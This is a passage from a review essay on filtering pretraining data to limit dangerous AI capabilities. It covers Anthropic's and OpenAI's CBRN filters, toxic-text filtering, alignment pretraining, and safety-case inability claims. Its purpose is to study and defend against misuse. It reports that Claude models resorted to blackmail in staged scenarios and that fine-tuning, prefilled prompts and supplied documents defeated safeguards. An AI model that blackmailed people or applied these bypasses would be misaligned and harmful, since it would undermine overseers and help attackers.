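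Both groups tested prediction and left the design of new sequences for later work. Wei and colleagues state that Evo 2's abilities are still too limited to be easily used for harm. That is reassuring about this model, but it has little to do with how durable the filter is, because an unfiltered model of similar quality would also be weak.

### Excluded data that anyone can download

The best argument for filtering a language model's training data was that an attacker would struggle to assemble good text on a real weapon. That argument hardly applies to viral sequences, which scientists have deposited in public databases for decades, in standard formats and with the organism recorded for each entry. They had good reasons to do so, including rapid vaccine development. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding and preparing the data out of their estimate because most of the data is public,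 and they warn that this may not hold for other kinds of data.

The labels that make the filter accurate also make it easy to reverse, since an attacker could use nearly the same rule to choose which sequences to put back. The sequences also need little adaptation, because the model was trained on data of the same kind. The attacker would still need the skill to fine-tune a model and enough knowledge of biology to use its predictions.

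Even a perfect filter that kept every viral protein out of the training data would not close this gap, because people could still download the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models themselves, or to the data needed to train them for dangerous tasks. Their finding that knowledge transferred poorly between virus families gives some support to data controls, because withholding one family's sequences would probably keep a model weak on that family. Such controls would be most useful for unpublished data, such as new measurements of how mutations change a virus. They would do little about sequences already copied around the world, or about models such as ESM-2, which was trained on viral sequences and which anyone can download.

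## Filtering at Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 stated which organisms they left out of the training data. Companies that build leading language models disclose less, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they tried filtering out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic published an encouraging experiment and then chose to rely on other safeguards. OpenAI filtered the training data of a model whose weights it released, but gave few details.

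### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch at Anthropic. One model in each pair trained on ordinary data, and the other on data from which a classifier had removed CBRN text. The researchers drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

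To find the text, they tried what they count as six methods, which fall into five kinds:

- a small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with a written description of the forbidden content in its prompt;
- a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, which marks a document as harmful if it predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does;
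- FastText, a very cheap classifier that counts pairs of neighbouring words;
- a list of names connected with such weapons, scored by how densely they appear in a document.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing these methods, so they had language models write some. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of the same model that does not refuse answered questions from WMDP. The researchers scored all the methods except the name list by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

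Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned it with the small model. They tested three filters: the small model alone, the small model combined with the name list, and the small model followed by the prompted Claude.

The third filter worked worst, even though it included the classifier that had scored best. Models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. If the second step only spared documents that the first had flagged, that could explain a weaker filter, but not a higher score than with no filter. The increase was small and may be noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the answers that language models had written for the test. They also suggest that harmfulness is hard to define in a prompt, and easier for a classifier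 to learn from examples.

This is a good reason to distrust a filter's score on a convenient test set, and it supports O'Brien and colleagues' decision to judge their filter by the models trained on the filtered data. A developer who published only the F1 score of 0.96 would have badly misled readers.

### How 2.9 points becomes 33 per cent

The researchers chose the small model alone as their filter. At the setting they highlight, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which they describe as a reduction of 33 per cent. The figure measures accuracy above the 25 per cent that a guesser would score:

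score kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's margin over chance was one-third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but the absolute change was only 2.9 points, because the unfiltered model scored little above chance. If each model guesses at random whenever it lacks the knowledge to answer, the unfiltered one could answer about 12 questions in every 100 from knowledge and the filtered one about 8.

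The small margin also makes the percentage imprecise. Both scores have an error of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22 and 44 per cent. The researchers also chose the filter and its setting using the same tests they report, so new questions might show a slightly smaller effect.

The 8.7 points may not all reflect knowledge, since a model can gain points on WMDP from patterns in the answer options. The drop of 2.9 points is better evidence than either score, because both models could use the same patterns.

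Filtering did not significantly reduce any of the harmless abilities the researchers measured, which included prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and school and college science. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some filter settings and falling at others. Aggressive filtering did the most damage to chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the weapons text.

By the same formula, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the margin on multiple-choice questions and 84 per cent of it on completion-style ones. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic did not disclose the size of its "medium" models or how much text the filter removed. Still, the Anthropic result is modest. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models could recover the capability through fine-tuning or by being given the missing text, though they list both as tests that someone should run.

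### Why Anthropic relied on other safeguards

In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic (and is not the Wei of the Evo 2 study), explained in a post on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Wei first described the appeal of filtering, which is that the company would not have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if a model knew little about a dangerous subject.

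But Anthropic's attempts had fallen short of that. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively little effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but that success would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more research with tools instead of relying on what they had learned in training.

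The first of these reasons fits the published experiment, in which a fairly narrow filter lowered the model's score by 2.9 points. The second is partly a forecast, since Wei gave no figures for the broad filters and did not say how much science they would have removed. The third is consistent with the open-book results, in which filtered models made good use of a document in the prompt.

The argument about tools matters especially for Anthropic because its testers give a model search and research tools even when testing its knowledge, according to the company's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models. In a trial of weapons planning, novices could also use Claude's research tools. To bring a model below Anthropic's danger threshold, a filter would therefore have to make the model unhelpful even with internet access. O'Brien and colleagues had a much easier goal in their main experiments,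 which was to keep a model from answering from its weights alone.

Anthropic relied instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. Wei argued that they defend well against misuse, and that the company can adapt them to other threats and update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. By contrast, a developer can't change a training data filter once the model has been trained.

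Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some evidence for this choice. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours. In a separate trial, 24 novices with science backgrounds planned how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a known jailbreak. The unprotected model clearly helped, but the group with the protected model did no better than the internet-only group.

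These results are encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic also notes that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to defeat.

One participant in the online discussion of Wei's post went further, arguing that a filtered model can still search, so the developer would need monitoring anyway, and good monitoring would make the filter unnecessary. This underestimates the chance that monitoring fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure, in which the blocking classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. That alone is not evidence that any contractor misused a model. But a filtered model would still lack the dangerous knowledge when a company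 leaves a classifier off by mistake. It would also lack that knowledge if someone stole the weights, which Anthropic considers unlikely because of its security.

### O'Brien's reply and the cost to science

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked how much harmless knowledge was lost for each reduction in dangerous capability, and whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple list of words or a more careful process. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook exams or involved long practical tasks designed by experts, and whether the company had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

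He also asked what Anthropic had put in place of the removed documents. In his own project, replacing the flagged text with more general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A company that skipped this step might conclude that filtering damages scientific knowledge more than it has to. Chen and colleagues did add documents to their filtered data, but they drew on a general pool and do not mention favouring biology.

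O'Brien took his filtered models' scores as a sign that a model could keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous capabilities, though he acknowledged the limits of multiple-choice tests.

Those limits explain much of the disagreement, because a researcher developing a vaccine needs far more than college biology. O'Brien's result and Wei's fear could both be right, since a filter might leave a model almost as useful to a student while removing most of its value to a virologist. Neither side has published a test of how well a filtered model helps with real research.

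In response, O'Brien proposed that the developer pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would go to more than 99 per cent of users. The developer would train the other version on the text that the filter had removed, and give it only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. O'Brien guessed that the general version might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate.

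In its July 2026 summary of GRAM, the method that confines a subject to a removable module, Anthropic called filtering "a blunt instrument" and objected that training two separate models would be prohibitively expensive. This is a fair objection to two complete pretraining runs, but O'Brien's versions would share nearly all of their pretraining. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. If those were of average length, one pass through them would add roughly a tenth to the computation. The developer would also have to do post-training twice, test and serve two models, and guard the weights of the unfiltered one. It is not yet known, at this scale, whether a model that learns virology late becomes as good at it as one that learned it alongside everything else.

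Classifiers also hinder scientific work. Anthropic reports that when it retrained its classifiers against new jailbreaks, they blocked more harmless material. On one set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of false alarms rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. For its Claude Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic (2026) uses broader safeguards that also limit some research abilities with both good and harmful uses. The company can lift these restrictions for a laboratory it has vetted and can correct a bad rule within days, whereas a scientist who needs knowledge that a filter removed from the training data has to supply it in the prompt or wait for another version of the model.

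O'Brien agreed that the trade-off is open to debate for closed models such as Claude, because they have other safeguards. He considered filtering more important for open-weight models, though by autumn 2026 he no longer thought it sufficient for them. Wei thought filtering might still make sense for subjects with few legitimate uses, or for papers on methods for controlling AI systems.

### Was Claude Opus 4 filtered?

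Another participant in the discussion reported that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text from the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to this participant, the company had hoped to keep the model below the threshold for its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards but could not show that it had succeeded. A model reaches that threshold if it can give people with a basic technical background significant help with CBRN weapons.

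Anthropic's documents from the time do not confirm this. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Deduplication removes repeated text, and classification could mean removing anything from spam to virology. The safeguards report lists the classifiers, refusal training, monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and checks on trusted users, but does not mention pretraining data. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has much the same list. However, the published safeguards report is redacted, and a company might leave out a measure it had tried without success.

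The test results are also inconclusive. Opus 4 gave better answers than human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on 18. Filtering could explain why the newer and generally stronger model did not improve, but a difference of one question means little, and Anthropic considers the human grading of this test unreliable.

In the weapons-planning trial, by contrast, novices with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, compared with 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, but it found 2.53 too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution.

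If the report is true, filtering the training data of Opus 4, a commercial model, did not support a claim that the model lacked a dangerous capability. Anthropic published no score for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, so its public conclusion is consistent with the filter having had a moderate effect or none.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI had a stronger reason to filter. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, which it could not protect with classifiers on its own servers.

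*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes in full a sentence about the filter from the model card that OpenAI published with the release. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. This statement is clearer than Anthropic's because it specifies the subject and the stage of training, but it omits how the filters work, how much text they removed and how many hazardous documents they missed.

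Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the filtering did very little, though he gave a 40 per cent chance that it had a large effect. In the published results, the larger model was close to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in general ability, and he saw no substantial weakness on any biology task. He had expected a good filter to remove virology text and so greatly lower the score on a test of practical virology, but he saw no sign of such a drop.

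This doubt is reasonable, but the comparison is a weak test of the filter. If OpenAI had used the same filters since GPT-4o, it may have used them for o3 and o4-mini as well, and comparing filtered models with each other doesn't show how an unfiltered one would have scored. Another participant in the discussion argued that gpt-oss did much worse on private tests than on well-known ones, which Greenblatt found plausible. If so, gpt-oss was less capable in general than it seemed, and biology might have been one of its stronger subjects, which would make it even less likely that the filter worked.

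OpenAI based its decision on a worst-case study as well as the filter. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by fine-tuning it, as an attacker might. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarded it for success, and let it browse the web. The model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but would not advance them substantially.

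This is much closer to a complete inability claim than a statement about filtering is, because it covers a particular model with a search tool, used by a team with the skill and equipment of a leading developer. But the attack shows only what one team achieved, and others may do better with later methods. The comparison with o3 is also only as reassuring as OpenAI's judgement of o3. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 25 per cent chance that gpt-oss would in hindsight qualify as High, and did not think OpenAI's tests had ruled this out. He still tentatively supported the release, partly because open models are useful for safety research.

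The study also doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The filter may have made a difference at first that the fine-tuning and web access then erased. To find out, OpenAI would have had to run the same attack on an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

### What developers disclose

Stella Biderman, the head of EleutherAI, told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford this kind of research, but "who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy about pretraining to competition and worries about copyright. She also rejected the excuse that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them, and saw *Deep Ignorance* as evidence against it.

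Anthropic's disclosures about training data changed little over the following year. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its system cards, Anthropic describes the filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in September or October 2026, in nearly the same words as it used for Opus 4. It again mentions deduplication and classification but does not say what content the classification targets. The description is therefore consistent with Anthropic having removed all weapons text from the training data or none of it.

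Despite the filtering, Anthropic treats all three models as able to give significant help with known weapons to someone with a basic technical background, and it protects them with classifiers. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic had already credited Claude Opus 4.6 with extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. That model scored 48 per cent on a test of practical virology, on which human experts averaged 22 per cent. Anthropic judged the risk "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards, which again did not include data exclusion.

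Anthropic does claim inability for a harder task, developing new chemical or biological weapons. It says, based on test results, that none of the three models reaches its threshold for this. Sonnet 5.5, for example, struggled with long, open-ended research. The claim is therefore about skill, which is hard to remove by excluding particular documents, and Anthropic will have to test it again for each stronger model.

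Filtering plays a larger part in the release of open weights. Maiwald and colleagues call it one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, and AISI notes that developers have sometimes used it to justify releasing the weights. The lack of detail about filtering is therefore more serious for gpt-oss than for Claude, where the safety argument depends little on the filter, if there is one. Outsiders can download gpt-oss, fine-tune it and measure what it can do, but they cannot measure how much of any remaining weakness comes from the filter, because only OpenAI could train the same model without it for comparison.

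## Filtering toxic text: knowledge against disposition

The filters described so far target knowledge. Developers also remove toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, hoping to improve the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Two studies from 2025 found that this filtering can backfire.

### Training only on safe text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and compared a model trained on all the raw text with one trained only on text that scored 0. They then taught the models to follow ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Because even harmless fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often, they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems before measuring how often the models complied with harmful requests.

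| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All of the raw text | 38.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on text that scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing the harmful text made the model slightly worse, while rewriting it helped. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The refusals were dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The moral education material consisted of those dialogues rewritten as articles.

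Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. They may be right, but the safe-only model also missed much harmless information that appeared in riskier text, and that loss could have contributed to the five-point rise.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. With ordinary text generation, the base model that never received them was the least safe of the four. This shows that filtering alone is worse than filtering combined with the rewritten text and refusals. It gives only limited support to the earlier finding that filtering alone is worse than no filtering, because none of the four models trained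 on raw text.

### Why seeing a behaviour might help a model avoid it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose a mechanism (this is not the Li who led the WMDP study). A network represents many concepts as directions in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers measure the overlap as

entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

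where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Suppose the directions for toxicity and religion have an entanglement of 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for religion, so the model becomes politer but worse at discussing religion.

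In a toy network with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. On this account, a model trained on clean text represents toxicity in a way that is entangled with other concepts, which makes toxicity hard to suppress without damaging them.

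To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25 per cent of the data. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the activations of the 25 per cent model than from those of the clean model. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but the classifiers were very accurate on more parts of the network.

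The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was steering, which shifts the activations away from toxicity while the model generates text. Another was DPO, the preference training that Łucki and colleagues used to teach refusals. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text, which rises if the method damages the model.

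| Model | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

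The 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained without 4chan text before treatment, but usually less toxic afterwards. Among treatments that did similar damage, the 4chan data clearly helped with weak steering and with DPO, but the benefit disappeared on Real Toxicity Prompts under heavier steering. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains on good examples, the data helped by only about two points. Under steering, toxicity began to rise again once the share of 4chan text exceeded 10 per cent.

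Li and colleagues also attacked the models with prompts optimised to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests to the clean model and 38.5 per cent of those to the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

Sam and colleagues found some support for the mechanism. The earlier they introduced their safety material, the more cleanly a classifier could separate safe from harmful text in the model's activations. But with ordinary text generation, the safest base models received the material after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. A clear internal distinction therefore does not guarantee good behaviour. It seems to help most when the developer uses it, as they did with a method that drops any continuation the model associates with harmful text.

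This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering. They would then have a model more toxic than one trained on clean text.

### Facts from few documents

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering held up better than post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of study filtered out different things. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can withhold them. Rudeness and a willingness to comply require no precise knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text. They therefore expect filtering to keep a model from acquiring precise knowledge, but not what they call propensities.

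To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned each on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for about 1,200 steps, and tested it on 250 other requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, but it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well on these models, but training them to comply incompetently with harmful requests did not.

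The vulnerability to examples makes sense if compliance is a disposition, because a few examples can show a model what kind of answer should come next but could not teach it virology. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is loose, though, since the biology models were four times as large and the studies used different filters, attacks and tests. The grader also considered both whether the model tried and whether its answer succeeded, so the scores mix willingness with ability. A cleaner experiment would apply one filtering method to biology and to toxic text in models of the same size, then attack the models in the same way.

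A model does not always need to know a subject to decline questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* showed this with medical refusals. But medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, and a harmful request may be harder to recognize if it uses only ordinary words.

Some evidence also suggests that models can develop bad conduct from harmless text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports tests in which filtering and rewriting could not stop a model from acting on unsafe behaviours it had generalised from safe data. Adding written reflections on safety throughout pretraining did stop it.

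### Persuasion, deception and exploit code

Some dangerous abilities, such as persuasion, are neither precise facts nor dispositions. A model can learn to persuade from advertisements, sermons, novels and letters of complaint, so removing every manual on manipulation would leave most of the relevant text in the training data. Persuading a particular person may require facts about them, but a user can put those in the prompt. Filtering would therefore probably fail for persuasion, even though persuasion is an ability rather than a disposition.

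Deception involves a willingness to mislead, which is a disposition, and the ability to invent plausible falsehoods, which is a general skill that any detective story helps to teach. Evading a particular safeguard may also depend on knowing how it works. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests removing text about honeypots (staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave) and about methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. That text is specialised and fairly rare, so it is a more promising target for filtering than deception in general. A model could still work out that a situation looks staged, or find the removed text with a search tool.

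An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A filter could remove the details of a known flaw, which may appear in only a few documents, but a model that can search could look them up. Finding a new flaw depends on reading code closely and noticing where it breaks, the same skill a programmer needs to fix bugs. A developer could not withhold the text that teaches this skill without ruining the model as a programming assistant.

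So a capability is a good candidate for filtering if a small set of documents teaches it and the model doesn't need those documents for harmless work. This matters more than whether the capability counts as knowledge. By this standard, specialised virology is a fairly good candidate, persuasion is a very poor one, and exploit writing is only slightly better than persuasion.

### Training text about AI systems

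Pretraining text includes many stories and papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model will learn from these texts how an AI is supposed to behave, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, using the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline. For one model they removed text about sinister non-human minds and most discussion of AI, together 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. For two others they kept all the data and added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The table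 shows how often each model chose the bad one.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did improve a disposition in this study, which O'Brien also co-wrote, so O'Brien and colleagues' rule has exceptions. But adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone.

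Some of the numbers are less alarming than they look, because the researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model choosing at random would pick the bad action half the time. The unfiltered model was close to that rate, and the model trained on extra stories of bad AI was no different from chance on the article scenarios. The last model's good result should also be discounted somewhat, because each article scenario had roughly 2,800 synthetic documents describing similar situations. The textbook scenarios had none, so they are the better test, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions.

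The effect persisted after ordinary post-training. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time and the model trained on good examples 9 per cent. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, which fits Li and colleagues' view that exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to train away.

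Results for larger models are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One version was trained on documents about good AI, another on documents about bad AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. The expected differences appeared on Tice and colleagues' own questions but were smaller. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three versions did equally well on average, and on one chat test the version trained on documents about bad AI scored better than the one trained on documents about good AI.

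Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which examined why Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model acted as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. They cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AI. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

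The two companies used different documents and different later training, which may explain why their results differ. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones, so their experiment shows that new text can help, but it doesn't show that the old text caused the blackmail. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually requires very prominent examples and little later training against it. The group writes AI scenarios and so has a stake in the question, but OpenAI's results broadly agree with its argument.

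Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) separate knowledge from disposition most clearly, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes, and trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when it costs money. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the ship chosen under the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

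In a second run, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model then lost its disposition to follow the charter, doing so only 13 per cent of the time. It still knew the rules, and in conversation it recited them and endorsed them about as often as before.

A fictional shipping company is very different from a request for help with a weapon. Maini and colleagues' best models also kept most of their good conduct after fine-tuning on mathematics, but mathematics problems, unlike the 164 examples, do not reward bad conduct. Someone trying to corrupt an open-weight model would choose examples that do. Writing a few hundred of them requires no expertise, whereas restoring knowledge that a filter removed requires text that contains it. Good conduct is therefore poor evidence that a model is unable to do harm, however early in training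 the model learns it.

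## Which inability claims each route supports

A model's good behavior supports the claim that it will not help with a dangerous task, while a lack of the knowledge the task requires supports the stronger claim that it cannot. To persuade a regulator of either claim, a developer has to show how the evidence supports it, which safety engineers do with a safety case.

### How a safety case works

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as material, such as test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

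In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start their hacking example with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Nobody can test this claim directly, so they break it into specific dangers, such as the model helping a non-expert find flaws in critical infrastructure. For each danger, they choose proxy tasks that testers can run safely, here security puzzles in which the solver looks for a hidden string of text. The test score supports the original claim only if the list of dangers is complete, failure on the puzzles predicts failure in a real attack, and the testers got the model to do its best.

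A *defeater* is a specific reason why the evidence may not support the claim. For example, a developer might argue that a model knows little hazardous biology because it scored 26 per cent on WMDP-Bio. One defeater is that training may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A good safety case lists its defeaters, then answers them or explains why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

Goemans and colleagues use "inability argument" for the claim that a system is not capable of something "even absent any safeguards". They distinguish it from a control argument, which relies on the safeguards in place, and from a trustworthiness argument, the claim that the system could do harm but will consistently behave well. Refusal training supports a trustworthiness argument, because it changes which questions a model will answer. Classifiers that screen a model's messages support a control argument.

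Data exclusion and unlearning are harder to classify. *Safety Cases* treats them as one method and classifies it as a control argument. It suggests that developers erase dangerous facts by filtering the training data or by unlearning, then periodically fine-tune the system on related questions to check whether it has relearned them. If it has, they would erase them again. The paper rates this argument as weak to moderate in strength, because many harmful strategies, such as persuading people, do not depend on specific facts.

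That rating still looks right, but the two methods should no longer be grouped together. An outsider can undo most of the effect of unlearning with ten passages of ordinary biology, so unlearning is a removable safeguard. Excluding the data leaves no such safeguard to remove, and an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Exclusion can therefore support a strict inability argument, while most unlearning supports only a control argument, which requires the developer to keep the weights secure. The plan to check for relearning also fails for open-weight models, because the developer cannot inspect or reset other people's copies.

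### Five claims, from weak to strong

The weakest claim is that a model does not do a task when ordinary users ask plainly. A stronger claim is that it cannot do the task when someone writes prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Stronger still is the claim that it cannot do the task after fine-tuning within a stated budget, or when given the relevant documents or a search tool. The strongest claim is that it cannot work out the missing knowledge for itself.

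The table shows how far the evidence supports each claim. Almost all of it is about answering questions on proxy knowledge, so a model might still be able to help with a real weapon even where a claim is marked "supported".

| Claim | Data exclusion | Unlearning, including circuit breaking | Refusal training | Exclusion plus circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not do the task as deployed | Supported: filtered models were close to guessing on completion-style questions | Supported: RMU brought one model down to 29% on WMDP-Bio | Partly: one model still complied with 12% of plain harmful requests | Supported: at least as good as filtering alone |
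| Cannot under hostile prompting | Mostly: held on completion-style questions, less well on multiple choice | Depends on the method: circuit breaking rose only to 28%, RMU to 54% | Not supported: supplying the opening words raised compliance to 85% | Best supported: also resisted solved examples in the prompt |
| Cannot after fine-tuning within a stated budget | Partly: language models stayed below an unfiltered twin, but protein models recovered on average for under $80 | Not supported for most methods: ten biology passages restored most of the score | Not supported: the same ten passages worked | Little better than exclusion: fine-tuning disables circuit breaking |
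| Cannot with documents or search | Not supported: filtered models answered well once they had the abstract | Circuit breaking only: it blocked answers even with the abstract, but nobody tested search | Not supported: models often missed harmful requests scattered through a long text | Partly, until someone fine-tunes the model |
| Cannot by its own reasoning | Untested for hazards: GPT-3.5 inferred a hidden city from distances | Untested for hazards: related facts may lead back to the answer | Not supported: the knowledge is still there | Untested |

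The claims get stronger only roughly in this order. Circuit breaking resists a document in the prompt but not a little fine-tuning, and the reverse is true of filtering. A developer whose model passes the fine-tuning test therefore cannot assume that it would also pass the test with a document, even though that test looks easier.

The rows that matter depend on who can access what. Users of a closed model with no fine-tuning service can still paste in a paper, so the developer needs evidence about prompts and documents. It also needs evidence about fine-tuning in case someone steals the weights. For an open-weight model, every row matters, and so do combined attacks. Fine-tuning together with the relevant abstract defeated the defenses of every model that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

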